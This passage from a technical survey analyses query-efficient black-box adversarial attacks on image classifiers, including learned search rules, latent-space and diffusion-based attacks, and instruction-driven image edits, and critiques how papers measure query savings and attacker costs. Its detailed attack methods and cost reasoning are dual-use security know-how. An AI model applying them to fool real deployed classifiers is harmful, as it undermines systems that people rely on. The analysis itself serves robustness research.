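Random search can also benefit from meta-learning. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) applies it to the rule by which Square Attack chooses its next square. In the original attack, the squares shrink at fixed fractions of the query budget, so the attacker has to set the budget beforehand. The attack picks each square's colour at random from eight combinations of maximal positive and negative changes to red, green and blue.

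Meta Square Attack replaces both rules with small neural networks, each with two hidden layers of ten neurons. The size network receives the number of queries so far and a running measure of recent success:

$$R^t=\gamma R^{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\frac{r^t}{0.25}.$$

Here $r^t$ is 1 if the last square improved the attack and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly the influence of older results fades. A logistic function turns the network's output $s'$ into a width between 1 pixel and the full image width. On a 32-pixel image, an output of 0 gives a square 16 pixels wide, and an output of −3 gives one 2 pixels wide. The colour network works similarly, with a separate success measure for each colour.

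Yatsura and colleagues trained both networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with white-box access to one adversarially trained ResNet18. They trained the networks so that each proposal improves the loss at the next step, ignoring its effect on later steps, because differentiating through a whole attack would give extremely noisy gradients.

The networks never receive the image or any gradients, so they can work on other datasets without changes. Their weights stay fixed after training, but their outputs change with the success measure. When many squares succeed, the size network keeps the squares large for longer, which makes sense because coarse changes still work.

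The evaluation uses robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A lower value means a stronger attack. The first row compares the learned rule with the better of two hand-designed schedules on 16 defended CIFAR-10 models. The other rows give robust accuracy for targeted attacks on an undefended ImageNet model.

| Query budget | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
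|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reduction on CIFAR-10 models, in points | 4.29 | 3.87 | 1.63 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-50, targeted: original Square Attack | 76.9% | 75.1% | 62.5% | 34.4% |
| ResNet-50, targeted: Meta Square Attack | 67.1% | 52.0% | 27.8% | 12.1% |

On the defended models, the learned rule mostly finds the same adversarial examples with fewer queries. For one adversarially trained model, it reduced robust accuracy to 63.9% with 500 queries, close to the 63.5% that the original attack reached with 1,000. At 5,000 queries, the difference almost disappeared, and the learned rule was slightly worse on at least one of the 16 models.

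In targeted attacks on ImageNet, Meta Square Attack was more effective with 2,500 queries than the original Square Attack was with 5,000, even though its learned rule had not been trained on ImageNet or on targeted attacks. Some of the gap may be due to a poor hand-designed schedule in the original. Yatsura and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement depends on how well the manual schedule suits each problem, and this comparison includes only one of the two schedules.

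The size network accounts for nearly all of the gain at small query budgets. Against one defended CIFAR-10 model, it lowered robust accuracy at 500 queries from 80.0% under the better manual schedule to 76.9%, and the colour network had no effect. At 5,000 queries, only the colour network helped, by 0.4 points or less. The colour network tends to choose black and white squares more often than chance.

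### What carries over from one attack to the next

The attacks differ in how much they relearn and in whether a second image makes the first one's queries more valuable.

| Attack | Learned in advance | Refitted during attacks | Does the saving depend on many images of one target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Attack | A map from images to gradients | The map, from a few measured values | No |
| Simulator Attack | How classifiers answer a sequence of queries | The local copy, from recent query pairs | No |
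| MCG | A generator of starting perturbations | The surrogate, from earlier attacks, and the generator, for each image | Only for about a tenth of it |
| Meta Square Attack | A rule for the size and colour of squares | Nothing, but the rule responds to recent successes | No |

In all four cases, the attacker can reuse the training across many images and targets. The attacker could also learn from past queries to a particular target, but most of these attacks discard them. As described, Meta Attack and the Simulator Attack appear to start each image from the meta-trained network, even after fitting that network to the target on previous images. Keeping the fitted weights would be an obvious extension, though a network fitted closely to one image might be a poor starting point for the next.

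### Learning without any preparation

If much of the benefit comes from reusing answers within an attack, an attacker may be able to skip the training phase. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces RIBA, which skips it and starts from scratch on every image. Krone et al. object that a dedicated training phase departs from the usual aim of black-box attacks, which is to find each perturbation independently with as few queries as possible.

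RIBA keeps a Gaussian search distribution, as NAttack does, and adds a small network, called a critic, that learns to predict how well a perturbation will work on the current image. After each query, the critic trains for 40 steps on the perturbations and query results collected so far. The search distribution then takes 120 steps towards perturbations that the critic rates highly, without using any queries. The critic does a similar job to the Simulator, but it has only six hidden neurons and needs no training data from other classifiers.

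Against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RIBA averaged 107 queries and Square Attack 147, and both fooled every image. Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA's settings on the same kind of model and dataset, which probably gave it some advantage. On ImageNet, the results were mixed:

| Attack | Inception-v3: average | Inception-v3: median | ViT-B/16: average | ViT-B/16: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 221 | 31 | 204 | 102 |
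| RIBA | 239 | 66 | 311 | 79 |

On Inception-v3, RIBA needed more queries than Square Attack on typical images but fewer on hard ones. For the most difficult 5% of images, it averaged 2,069 queries, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack. The pattern reversed on the vision transformer, where RIBA had a lower median query count but a higher average.

Reusing past answers more heavily reduced the number of queries only modestly. When Krone and colleagues cut the updates to the search distribution from 120 per query to 20, the average number of queries on CIFAR-10 rose from 107 to 120. Replacing log-probabilities with plain probabilities in the loss raised the average to 579.

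## Can general-purpose image generators replace attack-specific training?

TREMBA, CG-Attack and MCG all need a generator that the attacker trains for the attack. An attacker can instead download an image generator trained for ordinary uses and build a working attack on it. Some of these attacks need only the predicted label, and one fools most ImageNet classifiers with about ten queries per successful attack. It is much less clear whether the generator saves queries, because most of these attacks don't bound the norm of the perturbation, so their query counts can't be compared directly with those of norm-bounded attacks.

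### Encode, search, decode

The latent space comes from a pretrained autoencoder with encoder $E$ and decoder $G$. The encoder maps the original image $x_0$ to the code $z_s=E(x_0)$. Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image generator, contains such an autoencoder. Its diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step from codes rather than pixels. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 pixel values, but its code has 4,096 numbers.

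The attacker encodes the image, changes the code, decodes it and sends the result to the target model, then uses the model's output to choose the next change. With 100 random directions, the cosine formula gives about 0.15 for a code of 4,096 numbers, but this applies only to the part of the gradient that the decoder can express, which may be small. In Huang and Zhang's tests, searching with AutoZOOM's autoencoder worked worse than searching raw pixels. AdvFlow's trained flow was slower than an untrained one on undefended models.

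The first drawback of this method is that it alters the image before any attack begins. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports a control test that passed ImageNet photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without changing the codes. Classifiers mislabelled 10.2% of the reconstructions on average, though they may have mislabelled some of the originals too. The reconstructions averaged a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 25.98 decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is $-20\log_{10}$ of the root-mean-square change, so the change was about 0.050. Reconstruction error alone is therefore about as large as the usual ImageNet norm bound.

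The second drawback is that a decoder doesn't limit how far a pixel value can move. The attacker can clip the decoded image to the norm bound, but clipping undoes part of the change, and the search usually can't continue from the clipped image because no code decodes to it exactly.

### Label-only search among faces

Without scores, an attacker can't tell whether a failed image came close to success. Many label-only attacks, such as HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), therefore start from an image that the target model already assigns to the wanted class and move it towards the original photo without losing that label. Every intermediate result fools the model, and further queries only make the change less visible.

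Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, moved this search into the latent space of StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces. Their attack, Latent-HSJA, encodes the source photo and a photo of the target person into codes of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. It then solves

$$\min_{w}\|w-w_{src}\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(G(w))=y_{trg},$$

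where $F$ returns the predicted label.

The main target was a ResNet18 that recognises 307 people. The table compares Latent-HSJA with HSJA on raw pixels. SIM is a similarity score for faces (higher means more alike), and LPIPS measures the distance between two images in a neural network's internal features (lower means more alike).

| Queries | HSJA: SIM | Latent-HSJA: SIM | HSJA: LPIPS | Latent-HSJA: LPIPS |
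|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

Latent-HSJA is clearly ahead up to 5,000 queries, while images from HSJA, the pixel attack, are still visibly noisy. Latent-HSJA then almost stops improving, and HSJA overtakes it on both measures by 20,000 queries. The comparison favours Latent-HSJA because its attacked faces are scored against the generator's reconstruction $G(w_{src})$ instead of the photo. Na and colleagues also kept only images whose reconstruction had the same predicted label as the original, so the table doesn't show how much bad reconstructions would hurt the attack.

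An attacker needs a starting image that the model assigns to the target person. Na and colleagues found that random faces from a generator can supply one. With a generator trained on the same collection of celebrity photos, 1,000 random faces included a match for 242 of the 307 identities, and 5,000 included a match for 301. They note that such a face may really resemble the person, so it isn't an adversarial example by itself.

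### A semicircle between two codes

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, replace the face generator with a public autoencoder trained on ImageNet. Their attack, LGC, takes its search rule from CGBA, a label-only attack on pixels. Let $z_b$ be a code on the decision boundary, and let $D$ be its distance from $z_s$. Each round has three steps:

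1. The attacker queries small random variations of $z_b$. Adding up those that fool the model and subtracting those that don't gives an estimate of the direction $n$ that leads from the boundary into the wrong-label region. Round $t$ uses about $30\sqrt t$ queries for this.
2. The attacker draws a semicircle with its ends at $z_s$ and $z_b$, bulging towards $n$.
3. The attacker repeatedly halves the arc to find where the label changes. That point becomes the new $z_b$.

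A point on the semicircle at an angle $\psi$ from the line between $z_s$ and $z_b$ is at distance $D\cos\psi$ from $z_s$. The new boundary point is therefore never farther from $z_s$ than the old one. The arc runs from a point with a wrong label to the original image, so the label must change somewhere along it even if the boundary is strongly curved.

As an example, take a code of two numbers, with $z_s=(0,0)$ and $z_b=(8,6)$, so $D=10$, and an estimated direction of $n=(1,0)$. If the boundary is the straight line where the first number equals 8, its nearest point to $z_s$ is $(8,0)$, at distance 8. The semicircle has its centre at $(4,3)$ and a radius of 5, so it passes through that point. These are distances between codes, and the pixel change doesn't necessarily shrink with them.

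To avoid reconstruction error, Khine and colleagues never send the decoded image itself. They add only the difference between two decoded images to the original:

$$x=x_0+G(z)-G(z_s),$$

and clip the result to valid pixel values. Suppose that a pixel value is 0.62 in the photo, 0.57 in the reconstruction and 0.59 after the code changes. The decoded image would be off by 0.03 in total, mostly through poor reconstruction. The formula gives 0.64, which contains only the attack's change of 0.02.

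During an attack $z_s$ stays fixed, so the images this formula can reach are a shifted copy of the decoder's output, with at most $k$ dimensions when codes have $k$ numbers. Khine and colleagues also argue that the formula doubles the dimension of the search space, but they prove only that the set of all differences $G(z)-G(z')$, where both codes vary, has at most $2k$ dimensions. The formula's benefit must therefore come from the cleaner image.

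### How much smaller are the changes?

Khine and colleagues tested 200 images or image pairs per target model, with query budgets from 1,000 to 10,000. The table shows the average Euclidean length of the perturbation on ImageNet. For scale, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 gives a length of 19.4.

| Target and goal | Queries | HSJA | CGBA | LGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 1,000 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 7.3 |
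| ResNet-50, untargeted | 10,000 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| ViT, untargeted | 1,000 | 28.6 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| ViT, untargeted | 10,000 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 1,000 | 61.9 | 88.5 | 65.9 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 10,000 | 21.6 | 77.9 | 12.8 |

The untargeted ResNet-50 result is good evidence that a ready-made latent space can save queries. After 2,500 queries, LGC's average change was 3.9, smaller than any pixel attack in the test achieved with 10,000. On the vision transformer, CGBA did better, reaching 3.0 with 5,000 queries, while LGC was still at 3.1 after 10,000. Pixel attacks also ended with smaller changes on VGG16. Very small perturbations probably need fine patterns that the decoder can't produce.

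Khine and colleagues report a sixfold reduction compared with the state of the art in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, but the baseline for that figure is CGBA, the weakest attack in that row of the table. Compared with HSJA, the reduction is 1.7-fold, and HSJA was slightly ahead at 1,000 queries.

The prior worked on other kinds of images without retraining. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, targeted attacks using the prior on a ResNet-50 reached an average perturbation length of 10.2 after 10,000 queries, compared with 28.4 for HSJA.

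The paper doesn't fully support its claim that the targeted attack is black-box. The attack starts from an encoding of the target image, which sometimes loses the wanted label when decoded. When that happens, the attack adjusts the encoding with up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss. These steps require a classifier's gradients, but the paper doesn't specify which classifier. The attack isn't black-box if the gradients come from the model under attack, and it needs a surrogate after all if they come from another classifier.

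On faces, Khine and colleagues also report a SIM of 0.9999 for LGC and 0.811 for Latent-HSJA after 10,000 queries. The Latent-HSJA figures are identical to those from 2022, so they almost certainly come from the older paper and its classifier. The two papers also define SIM differently, one as a face-similarity score and the other as structural similarity. The comparison therefore can't show how much LGC improves on Latent-HSJA.

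### Diffusion models with and without retraining

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six score-based attacks to the latent space of a diffusion model, without a surrogate. The attack changes the latent code between denoising steps, so later steps can smooth out unnatural changes. On ResNet-50, it outperformed Latent-HSJA even when Latent-HSJA had ten times the query budget. But Latent-HSJA receives only labels, not scores, and tests by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that ten times as many queries may not make up for that.

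Query counts fall much further when the attacker retrains the generator. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Stable Diffusion but trains its denoising network on adversarial examples for two surrogate models, VGG-16 and a vision transformer. Its untargeted attacks on six ImageNet classifiers averaged 1 to 17 queries, with success rates above 95%. The median was one query on every target, so this is mostly a transfer attack, and its savings come more from the surrogates than from the pretrained generator. The stated norm bound of 16/255 is doubtful because the method as described limits the change to the latent code, which doesn't limit the change to the pixels.

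### Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Transfer Attack* keeps Stable Diffusion's autoencoder unchanged and uses a surrogate's gradients to search its codes. For 150 steps, the attack changes the code to raise the surrogate's classification loss, averaged over random resizing and cropping. It smooths the change every ten steps. The search does not query the target.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the finished images fooled nine classifiers, including the surrogate, 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best rival transfer attack. The lead was largest on a vision transformer, at 71.3% against 49.5%. In 100 analyzed images, the perturbations had a much larger share of their energy at low frequencies than the rivals' perturbations did, which may help them transfer between architectures and survive attempts to clean the image.

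The size of the perturbations probably helps too. The attack penalizes changes above 16/255 but doesn't forbid them. A strict limit would guarantee a PSNR of at least 24.05 decibels, but the attack's images averaged 22.26, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps on the 0–255 scale. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the average success rate was 98.4%, but the change was about 29 steps. Varying the nominal limit from 4 to 32 steps hardly affected the success rate, which suggests that the penalty has little effect. The rival attacks had lower success rates but also made smaller changes, so the comparison isn't between perturbations of equal size.

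These results don't measure query savings, because the attack finds its codes with exact gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. Its images could serve as starting points for a query attack, as transferred examples do in DifAttack++, but measuring any saving would require running that attack and counting the queries.

### Searching through descriptions

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* introduces the most radical alternative, Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), which edits the photo by written instruction instead of adding small perturbations. ASA uses two public models without further training. Gemma 4, a language model that also reads images, writes the instructions, and the image editor FLUX.2 carries them out.

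In each round, the language model proposes one new background, one change of weather or atmosphere, and one change of material or colour. The attack uses the target's confidence scores to find which edit came closest to causing a misclassification. It then adds the other edits to that one in turn, keeping each only if it improves the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct label leads by 0.6 after a new background, by 0.2 after fog and by 0.4 after a new colour. The attack starts with fog and adds the new colour. If that narrows the lead to 0.1, it keeps both and tries adding the background. The language model uses these results to propose the next round's edits.

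An attack succeeds if the target gives a wrong label and the language model, now acting as a verifier, accepts the edit as plausible and the main object as unchanged. A wrong label doesn't count if the instruction named that class. The limit is 100 queries per image. The published average query counts include only successful attacks, so the last column below also includes failures, counted as 100 queries each.

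| Target model | Success rate | Average queries, successes | Average queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 | 24.8 |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 | 22.1 |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 | 33.4 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 8.3 |

The first round takes up to five queries, so with an average of nine, the attack usually ends in the second round. Adversarial training gave no visible protection, which makes sense because it prepares a model for small pixel changes rather than fog. ASA took 26 seconds per image and needed no preparation, while AdvFlow took 132 seconds and CG-Attack took 730 seconds.

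The instructions found for ConvNeXt also work on other photos. When they were applied unchanged to 21,500 new images of the same classes, ResNet-50 mislabelled 50.1% of the edited images. It still mislabelled 33.8% with instructions from a version of ASA without guided search, so much of the effect may come from editing the photo at all, together with ResNet-50's ordinary errors.

### When does an edited image keep its label?

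An adversarial example must keep its original correct label. Under a small norm bound it almost always does, because a faint pattern doesn't change what the image shows. An image edit, however, can change the correct label. For example, if an editor recolours a Granny Smith apple red, the apple no longer belongs to ImageNet's "Granny Smith" class, so a classifier that stops predicting that class hasn't made a mistake.

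ASA relies on its verifier to catch such cases, but the verifier is the same language model that writes the instructions, and the study reports no human check of the labels. The search makes the verifier's errors more likely to matter because edits that damage the object are especially likely to change the prediction, so they make up a larger share of the edits the verifier checks than of all edits. After a rejection, the attack also keeps trying until the verifier accepts an edit. The true success rate is therefore probably lower than the table suggests, but measuring the difference would require human judges.

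Software-testing researchers, who use generators to find inputs that a model gets wrong, have worked on this problem for longer. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compared automatic checks with human judgements and examined whether images keep their labels. It cites an earlier finding by Riccio and Tonella that failure-inducing images are more often invalid when the model under test is good. If this also holds for adversarial attacks, high success rates against strong classifiers need the most careful checking.

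*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) had 364 people judge misclassified images from generative models, with two people judging each image. The researchers chose human judges because automatic validators only test whether an image resembles the training data, so they would pass a realistic picture of the wrong object.

In the user study for *Latent Transfer Attack*, eight people judged 19.0% of the attack's images to be originals, compared with 91.5% of untouched photos. This is weak evidence of whether the images kept their labels, because an image can look edited and still clearly show a cat. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for having people evaluate adversarial examples that have no norm bound, and applies it to colour-based and diffusion-based attacks.

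### Query counts under different measures

A norm-bounded attack such as Square Attack stops at the first wrong label it finds within the bound, and its query count is the number of queries needed to find that label. LGC and Latent-HSJA have a wrong label almost from the start and use their queries to shrink the change to the image. ASA stops at the first wrong label that its verifier accepts, however many pixels have changed, so its query count measures something different from Square Attack's.

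There is no fixed conversion between the measures. Brightening a whole photo by 0.06 exceeds a norm bound of 0.05, though a viewer would hardly notice. A fine checkerboard pattern that changes pixels by 0.05 stays within the bound but can be easier to see. Researchers could count the queries needed to reach a given level of similarity, as Khine and colleagues do in some of their plots, but the ranking of attacks can then depend on the similarity measure used.

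In Khine and colleagues' tests on the vision transformer, CGBA had the smaller Euclidean change after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks (1.7 against 3.1), but LGC had the better LPIPS score (0.010 against 0.019). LGC's default autoencoder is built on the classifier VGG16. When they replaced it with one built on ResNet-50, the Euclidean change rose by only 4%, but LPIPS rose to 0.018, almost the same as CGBA's. LPIPS compares features from a classifier, often a VGG network, so part of LGC's perceptual advantage may come from using a similar network in its autoencoder.

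A researcher could isolate a pretrained generator's contribution by running the same search through its decoder and through bilinear resizing, with the same feedback and norm bound. AutoZOOM's comparison of the two comes closest to this test, but it had no hard norm bound.

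## How large are the savings when attacks are compared on equal terms?

Published query counts differ partly because researchers average over different sets of images, stop at different limits and tune rival methods with varying care. Hardly anyone counts the work of preparing the prior. In fairer comparisons, trained generators still need fewer queries than attacks that use no surrogate. But attacks that use the surrogates' gradients directly, without training a generator, often need about as few queries as generators, and sometimes far fewer. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from having good surrogates.

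### Two attacks and four averages

Suppose attack A succeeds on 98% of images and averages 1,000 queries per success, while attack B succeeds on 90% and averages 800. Both stop after 50,000 queries on an image. The usual average counts only successes, so it ranks B first, even though B used 50,000 queries on each of the 10% of images where it failed.

Huang and Zhang correct for this with an adjusted mean. Let $s_i$ be the success rate of attack $i$, $q_i$ its average over successes, $s_{\max}$ the highest success rate in the comparison and $Q$ the query limit. The adjusted mean is

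$$q_i^*=\frac{(s_{\max}-s_i)\,Q+s_i\,q_i}{s_{\max}}.$$

For B this gives $(0.08\times50{,}000+0.90\times800)/0.98\approx4{,}816$. A has the highest success rate, so its figure stays at 1,000.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over successes | 1,000 | 800 | B |
| Average divided by success rate | 1,020 | 889 | B |
| Adjusted mean | 1,000 | 4,816 | A |
| Average over all images, failures counted as 50,000 | 1,980 | 5,720 | A |

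Zheng and colleagues use the second measure to compare how hard different target models are to attack. It equals the number of queries used per success if a failed attack uses no more queries than an average successful one. It greatly understates that number when failed attacks run to the query limit.

A drawback of the adjusted mean is that it depends on the other attacks in the table. If a third attack succeeded on every image, A's adjusted mean would rise from 1,000 to 1,980 without any change to A. The adjusted mean also depends heavily on the query limit, which determines how many queries a failure counts as. With the same success rates and averages but a limit of 3,250, A and B would tie.

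The adjustment for failed attacks can account for much of a published mean query count. In Huang and Zhang's targeted test on VGG19, the adjusted mean was 40,195 queries for AutoZOOM and 12,283 for NES. Averaged over successful attacks alone, the means are about 12,600 and 10,800. AutoZOOM needed only slightly more queries than NES when it succeeded, but it succeeded on only a quarter of the images.

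### Images that every attack can fool

Another way to handle failures is to average only over images on which all the compared attacks succeed. Dolatabadi and colleagues do this in their main comparison, where AdvFlow averages 422 queries on the CIFAR-10 model defended by FreeAdv. In the same paper's tables comparing versions of AdvFlow, the average for the same attack and model is 924.

The paper doesn't state which images the second figure covers, but it is apparently the average over all of AdvFlow's successes. The results on the undefended model support this reading. All four attacks succeed on nearly every image there, so the two kinds of average should be almost equal, and they are 949 and 950.

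On the FreeAdv model, AdvFlow succeeds on 41.2% of images and SimBA on 35.5%, so both succeed on at most 35.5%. The main comparison uses only these shared images and leaves out the harder ones on which only AdvFlow succeeds. If the shared set is as large as 35.5%, AdvFlow must have averaged about 4,100 queries on the other 5.7% for its average over all successes to reach 924.

Both averages are valid, but 422 is the one to compare with NAttack's 875, which covers the same images. Comparing 924 with 875 would make AdvFlow look slower simply because it fooled more of the difficult images. But 924 is the better estimate of how many queries a successful attack would take, and neither figure includes the 59% of images on which AdvFlow failed. The common set also shrinks whenever a researcher adds a weak attack to the comparison, which tends to lower every attack's average.

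### Medians and success curves

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, report medians because they consider means unsuitable for distributions with such long tails. AdvFlow's median on the FreeAdv model is 200 queries in both tables, even though one mean is more than twice the other.

A median has the opposite weakness. For many of the attacks that use surrogates, the median is 1, which only means that the first guess worked on at least half of the images. Two attacks with a median of 1 can still differ by thousands of queries on the remaining images, where the search matters.

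A success curve avoids both problems. It gives the share of images, $S(q)$, that the attack has fooled within $q$ queries. The average over all images, with every failure charged at the limit $Q$, is the area above this curve:

$$\sum_{q=0}^{Q-1}\big(1-S(q)\big).$$

Anyone with the full curve can therefore calculate that average for any limit up to $Q$. Curves can also cross, in which case no single number ranks the attacks correctly. In targeted tests on ImageNet, Cai and colleagues found that TREMBA was ahead of GFCS (Lord and colleagues' attack) at small query counts, but GFCS caught up after nearly 100 queries.

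How often an attack checks for success affects all of these measures. Dolatabadi and colleagues checked NAttack and AdvFlow only every 200 queries. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, NAttack averaged 238 queries, which is possible only if at least 81% of the images had succeeded by the first check. Those images could each have needed anywhere from 1 to 200 queries. SimBA also averaged 238 on the same images, but its median was 126, while NAttack's was 200, the lowest possible with these checks. With more frequent checks, NAttack might well have come first.

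### Query limits and tuning

An attack that needs thousands of queries per image can succeed reliably under a high query limit and almost never under a low one. P-RGF is an example. Huang and Zhang allowed 50,000 queries, and P-RGF's targeted attacks on ImageNet succeeded on 89% to 96% of images. Cai and colleagues allowed 500 queries, and almost none of P-RGF's targeted attacks succeeded, even though the norm bound was twice as large, which should make the task easier.

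A low query limit can also make an attack's average look better, because slow successes become failures and are left out of the average. TREMBA's targeted attacks averaged 70 to 100 queries in the test by Cai and colleagues, compared with roughly a thousand in its original paper. The larger norm bound accounts for some of this drop, but an attack that stops at 500 queries also cannot average more than 500 over its successes.

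Tuning can matter as much as the choice of attack. Lord and colleagues attacked 2,000 images per target model, using a single ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Two of the attacks they compared, ODS-RGF and SimBA-ODS, use output-diversified sampling (ODS), which takes its search directions from the surrogate's gradients. The table gives median queries for untargeted attacks, all with success rates above 95%.

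| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, its own default settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, default settings of ODS-RGF | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| SimBA-ODS, its own default step size | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, step size ten times larger | 15 | 11 | 36 |

When ODS-RGF and P-RGF use the same settings, they perform almost equally on VGG-16, and P-RGF is clearly better on ResNet-50. ODS-RGF seems much better only when their settings differ. Increasing the step size reduced SimBA-ODS's median query count by a factor of seven to eight, a bigger improvement than many new priors have achieved over the attacks they were built on.

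Huang and Zhang tuned the learning rate for every attack and used the same sample size throughout. They also tried other sample sizes on one model, and TREMBA stayed ahead. Dolatabadi and colleagues tuned NAttack and AdvFlow on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and kept those settings for the defended classifiers. They ran SimBA with almost all the settings from its public code. So AdvFlow's advantage over NAttack on defended classifiers doesn't come from tuning AdvFlow on those classifiers, although either attack might do better there with other settings.

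### Costs outside the query count

Training a generator also requires training images, computing time and, in some methods, surrogate models. Training one TREMBA generator for 500 passes through its 49,000 training images means processing 24.5 million examples, each through the generator and all four surrogates. AdvFlow's CIFAR-10 flow was trained for 350 passes, which is 17.5 million examples if each pass covers the full training set of 50,000. However, it needs no surrogate, and the same flow can be used against every target model.

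Whether this pays off depends on how many images the attacker wants to change. Let $C$ be the one-time cost of preparation, $p$ the price of a query, $q_0$ and $q_1$ the average queries per image without and with the generator, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ the computing cost per image. The generator pays for itself once the number of attacked images $N$ satisfies

$$N>\frac{C}{p\,(q_0-q_1)-(c_1-c_0)}.$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, it never does. The averages should include failures, for the reasons above. If the attacker needs one generator per target class, $C$ is the cost of the surrogates and data plus the number of target classes times the cost of training one generator.

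Suppose that training TREMBA's generator costs $100 (an invented figure), that queries cost $2.40 per thousand, as at Clarifai in 2018, and that TREMBA and Trans-P-RGF have the same computing cost per image. In Huang and Zhang's tests, TREMBA used 188 fewer queries per image than Trans-P-RGF in untargeted attacks on ResNet34. That saves about 45 cents per image, so the generator would pay for itself after 222 images. In targeted attacks on VGG19, TREMBA used 1,409 fewer queries per image, which saves $3.38, so the generator would pay for itself after 30 images. But each target class needs its own generator, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost $100,000 and take about 30,000 attacks to recover.

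The resources that should be counted also depend on the baseline. A comparison with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, should include the resources needed to obtain the surrogates and train the generator. If the baseline uses the same surrogates without a generator, only the generator's training is additional.

An attacker may be limited by the number of queries rather than by money. One who can send only a hundred before losing access may find a generator worthwhile even for a single image.

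### What the benchmarks ran and what they quoted

Mahmood and Rathbun survey 20 black-box attacks and collect their results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the original papers, without rerunning the attacks. The survey includes TREMBA, P-RGF and Meta Attack (which it calls qMeta), but not NAttack or AdvFlow. Its main contribution to the question of savings is a framework for deciding which published results are comparable, based on what each attacker knows and which constraints apply. The framework can rule out unfair comparisons, but it can't correct for poor tuning or a coarse success check in the original experiments.

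Zheng and colleagues ran the attacks in BlackboxBench, which contains 29 query-based attacks (16 score-based and 13 label-only) and 30 transfer attacks. Their 14,950 evaluations each tested one attack on one target model under one setting. Only 988 involved score-based attacks.

| Attack | *Back in Black* | BlackboxBench |
|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | Quoted | Not included |
| Meta Attack | Quoted | Not included |
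| P-RGF | Quoted | Run |
| AdvFlow, NP-Attack | Not included | Run |
| CG-Attack, MCG | Not included | Run |
| BASES | Not included | Run |
| NAttack | Not included | Not included |

The surrogate-assisted attacks led the benchmark. MCG did best among them, but Zheng and colleagues describe P-RGF's performance as remarkably comparable, even though MCG trains a conditional generator and P-RGF trains nothing. AdvFlow eventually succeeded on most images but used many queries for nearly all of them. Among the attacks without surrogates, Square Attack was the best random search and Signhunter the best gradient estimator.

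The advantage of surrogates was less clear when the norm bound was very tight. At 1/255, MCG and Square Attack tied for the highest success rate, at 31%, according to Zheng and colleagues.

BlackboxBench isn't completely independent, since it shares an author with both MCG and CG-Attack. P-RGF's strong result is therefore more convincing, because the benchmark's team had no similar stake in that attack. The choice of test images seems to matter little. Zheng and colleagues repeated the ImageNet tests on five random sets of 1,000 images, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same, though query counts varied widely between individual images.

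### Using the surrogate's gradient directly

P-RGF is the simplest alternative to a trained generator. Let $v$ be the surrogate's gradient at the current image, scaled to length one. Instead of purely random directions, P-RGF tests directions of the form

$$u_i=\sqrt{\lambda}\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,\xi_i,$$

where $\xi_i$ is a random direction of length one at right angles to $v$. The attacker adds a small multiple of each $u_i$ to the image, queries the target and measures how the loss changes. Weighting each direction by that change and averaging gives the gradient estimate. With $\lambda=1$, the attack relies entirely on the surrogate. With $\lambda$ near zero, it relies almost entirely on the random directions.

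Even a poor surrogate gradient can save many queries. If the surrogate gradient $v$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the target's gradient, random sampling on a 224 by 224 colour image would need about 1,520 directions to reach the same similarity. The best value of $\lambda$ depends on this similarity, which the attacker has to estimate with further queries.

GFCS relies on the surrogate more heavily. Its name stands for "Gradient First, Coimage Second", where the coimage is the set of all combinations of the surrogate's class-score gradients. Each step works as follows:

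1. The attacker finds the two classes that the target currently scores highest and computes the gradient of the margin between them on a surrogate.
2. The attacker adds a step of fixed length along this gradient and queries the target. If the loss doesn't improve, the attacker tries the opposite direction.
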